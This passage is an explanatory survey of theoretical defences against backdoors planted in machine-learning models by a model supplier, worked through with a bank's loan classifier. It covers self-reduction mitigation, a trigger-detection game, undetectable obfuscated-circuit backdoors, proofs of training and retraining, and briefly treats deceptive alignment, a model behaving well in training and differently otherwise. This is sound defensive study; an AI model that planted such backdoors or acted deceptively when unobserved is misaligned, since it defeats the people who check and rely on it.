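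Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw a random application, run a line from the customer's application through it to the edge of the allowed region, and choose a second point on that line. They favour distant points, with a density proportional to *r*ⁿ⁻¹ at distance *r* from the customer's application in *n* dimensions, so that the second point, like the first, is a uniform draw from the whole region. If they chose evenly along the line and the customer were at the centre of a 20-dimensional ball, half of the second points would fall within the inner half of the radius. That inner region holds only about one millionth of the volume (2⁻²⁰), so Snoogle could corrupt all of it with almost no effect on accuracy.

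The bank then extends the straight line through the two scores back to the customer. Suppose the points are at distances 0.95 and 0.90 from the customer and have scores of 2.90 and 2.80. The score rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the customer's score is 2.90 − 0.95 × 2 = 1.00. The bank repeats this on many lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted points have little effect.

Small errors grow a lot in this calculation. If the first score had been 2.91, the slope would have been 2.2 and the customer's score 0.82, so an error of 0.01 would have become 0.18. In the theorem, Snoogle's model therefore has to be within δ/(20n) of the right score on at least 99% of applications for the calculated score to be within δ. With n = 20 fields and δ = 0.1, the model has to be within 0.00025.

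| Pattern of the correct answers | What the bank gets | What Snoogle's model must achieve | Records needed to treat it | Records needed to train anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy | A whole model | Error rate of at most (τ/12)² for yes-or-no answers | Some | Some, but training can take far longer |
| Linear | One score, within δ | Within δ/20n on 99% of inputs | None | At least in proportion to *n* |
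| Polynomial of degree *d* | One score, within δ | Within about δ/(nd²)^d, ignoring constants, on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | None | At least *n* to a power proportional to *d* |

In the basic linear method, Snoogle still has complete control of the answer within the tolerance. If the bank approves scores above zero and a customer should get −0.05, a tolerance of 0.1 is enough for Snoogle to get that customer the loan. One of two partial remedies from Goldwasser and colleagues adds a random offset to the score and rounds it to a coarse grid. With a tolerance of δ and a grid spacing of 10δ, Snoogle can change the result with a probability of at most about 10%, but the scores are accurate only to within 11δ.

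The other remedy uses trusted records to measure how far Snoogle has tilted the scores, then subtracts the tilt. This makes the average answer exactly right for every customer, though Snoogle can still make individual answers more variable. The error also grows by a factor of about *n*^0.9 instead of *n*. This remedy assumes that the noise in the true outcomes is harmless and independent of the application.

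Local mitigation takes little computation per answer, but the bank has to keep using Snoogle's model. It should also run its own copy, because the proofs treat the model as a fixed function. If the bank sent its queries to Snoogle's servers, Snoogle could notice that they lay on lines through a single application and change its answers accordingly.

### Why no method can cover every task

Mitigation can take fewer resources than training because the bank can query a mostly correct model on any input, whereas training uses only the records the bank has. Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that this advantage disappears if a method has to work for every distribution of data.

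Suppose a mitigation method did work for every distribution, and Snoogle's model were completely honest. The bank could collect a large random sample of labelled records and treat it as the whole population. Whenever the method queried the model, the bank could look up the answer in the sample. The method would produce a model that was accurate on the sample and, if the sample were large enough, on the real population too. The bank would then have trained a good model from records alone, with about the same amount of computation, and would not have needed Snoogle's model.

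This argument doesn't rule out the methods above, because they work only when inputs are spread uniformly over a known region. A sample treated as a population is far from uniform, so the bank couldn't run those methods on it.

Knowing the distribution isn't sufficient, though, because the correct answers also need some structure that connects them. If a coin toss decided the correct answer for every input, learning some of the answers would reveal nothing about the rest. A mitigator that used *k* records and *q* queries could then do no better than memorise *k* + *q* answers, and a learner could match it with about 2(*k* + *q*) random records. Nobody has a general account of which structures are enough. Both results concern black-box methods, so a method that reads the weights might do better.

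### How far this is from language

None of these theorems covers a language model. They require inputs distributed uniformly over a simple region, but prompts are a tiny, irregular subset of all possible token strings. They also require a formula that computes the answer to a chosen input from the answers to random ones, and none is known for language models.

A defender could compare replies to several paraphrases of a prompt, but paraphrases are not random draws. They all stay close in meaning to the original, so an attacker who corrupted the whole topic would corrupt every reply. Alam and Saalmann say it is an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

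The theorems probably don't cover even the loan classifier, since incomes are not uniformly distributed. Where a linear rule does hold, the bank hardly needs the removal method, because with 20 fields it could fit a new rule to a few hundred of its own records.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a different question, namely when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They set up a game between an attacker and a defender:

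1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x\**, but may disagree with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

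The defender can read the whole function, but if the attacker could pick the trigger, *f* and *f\** would be interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its best possible chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if income is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can approve the poorer of two customers and refuse the richer one. For a class of VC dimension *d*, the defender's best chance is roughly 1 − *d*ε, ignoring constants, and never below one half.

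The winning strategy is a form of distillation. The defender labels a small random sample with the suspect function, learns a new function from it, and compares the two functions' answers on the input being checked, then repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote. If *f\** disagrees with *f* on one input in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 has at most a one in five chance of containing any disagreement, so most of the new functions learn only from correct answers. For a class with *d* = 21, such as weighted sums of 20 fields with a cutoff, the proof gives an error of about 0.3% with enough votes.

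Ordinary distillation has no such guarantee. The proof works because the class is simple, the trigger is random and the backdoor changes few answers. If the class is too rich for the number of samples, a model from it could fit the data and still give wrong answers on inputs with the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient computation. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all circuits of reasonable size can't be defended efficiently. In their proof, the original function is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to compute random-looking answers. The attacker makes a second circuit whose key works everywhere except at the trigger, and hard-codes the opposite answer there. After obfuscation, no efficient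 defender can tell that this answer is wrong. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence in this game can protect all networks. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce a network that can't be defended.

Some classes of functions have defences that are much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. If a backdoor changes the answer for one input without affecting many others, that input must be at the end of a very long branch in at least one of the two trees, the original or the backdoored one. In a tree with 1,000 endings, a random input goes through 30 or more tests with a probability of at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. The defender can therefore count the tests and reject the input if there were too many. Christiano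 and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses information about how the function reached its answer, but they have few other examples.

The two theories of defence differ in most of their assumptions.

| | Random self-reduction | Defendability game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input under attack | The attacker | Chance |
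| Defender's access to the model | Black-box | White-box |
| Correct labelled records | Available to the defender | Not available |
| True answers | May be noisy | Match a function in the class exactly |
| Goal | Nearly the same answer whatever the supplier did | Decide whether this input is the trigger |

The game chooses its trigger at random, which makes it a poor fit for Snoogle. A signed application would almost never arise by chance among the bank's customers, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The game fits better if Snoogle has to favour a particular customer whom it didn't choose.

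Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it appears to be in training and to behave differently otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy fails at the same point, because nothing would ensure that the inputs triggering such behaviour are random. They also doubt defences based on learning in that setting, since learning would have produced the problem.

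### Correcting an answer without spotting the attack

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that detecting a bad input and giving a good answer to it are equivalent problems for classification but not for tasks that generate an output, such as text. Their attacker sends misleading inputs to an honestly trained model, so the theorem isn't directly about planted backdoors.

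One half of the equivalence holds because a defender who can compute the right label can compare it with the model's, and a mismatch suggests a problem. This check fails when a task has many good answers, since two good answers can differ. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task where a defender can answer well, using far fewer samples than the original training did, but provably can't detect the attack.

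*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later version of the work, compares a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who does more computation after seeing each input. For one artificial generative task, again under cryptographic assumptions, the second defender resists attackers who would defeat any fixed model trained with the same resources. If something similar held for backdoors, removing a backdoor's effect from each answer as it was needed could work where no repaired model would. Nobody seems to have proved this for a planted backdoor, and the task is built out of encryption, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary language.

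### Proof of honest training

The bank can also try to stop Snoogle from planting a backdoor, and Alam and Saalmann describe two ways to do this. In one, Snoogle gives the bank a cryptographic proof of training, and an honest party supplies the random numbers. The proof is quick to check and can keep Snoogle's data secret. In the other, the bank has private records, and the two companies run the training as a joint encrypted computation. Neither sees the other's data, and Snoogle can't depart from the procedure.

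| Backdoor | Proof of training, Snoogle's random numbers | Proof of training, trusted random numbers | New training with trusted data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit in the weights | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Fourier backdoor | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Altered architecture | Ruled out if the bank checked the agreed design | Ruled out if the bank checked the agreed design | Ruled out |
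| Poisoned records | Possible | Possible | Ruled out only if the data really are clean |

Neither method stops poisoning. If the loan broker's doctored records are in the archive, the proof certifies that Snoogle trained on them faithfully. Alam and Saalmann point out that cryptography in general can force people to follow a procedure but not to use honest inputs.

The proof of training can still make poisoning less dangerous. By Kaneko's theorem, poisoned labels can't install a cryptographic trigger if the architecture, starting weights and random numbers don't depend on the secret. The bank can enforce those conditions with trusted randomness and an agreed design. The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as those the model will receive, which the proof doesn't establish. Snoogle should also have to commit to its data before it sees the random numbers,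 or it could choose records to suit them.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation these methods require. Alam and Saalmann say that models are so large that the methods need practical work before they are efficient. A proof can be produced for a model already on the market only if its developer kept the necessary records.

### Training anew

If the bank trains its own model from trusted data, with trusted code and an architecture it has checked, it removes every backdoor that Snoogle could have put into the weights, the random numbers or the architecture, including those that no test can detect. This guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the pattern of correct answers. It weakens if the bank reuses part of Snoogle's work. Keeping Snoogle's architecture can keep an architectural backdoor, starting from its weights amounts to retraining, and using its model to label the data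 amounts to distillation.

The guarantee also covers only planted backdoors. A new model will still have adversarial examples and may learn its own shortcuts from the data.

For a loan classifier with a few dozen fields, training a new model from scratch may be the easiest option. The bank has its own records of who repaid, and standard software can fit a simple model in minutes. The bank would lose any accuracy that Snoogle's expertise added, and it would have to check the records for signs that someone like the broker had tampered with them.

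Training a new large language model from scratch means paying the entire cost of development, which most buyers were trying to avoid. Trusted data may be harder to get than computing power, because the training text usually comes from more web pages than any buyer can read, and anyone could have written them.
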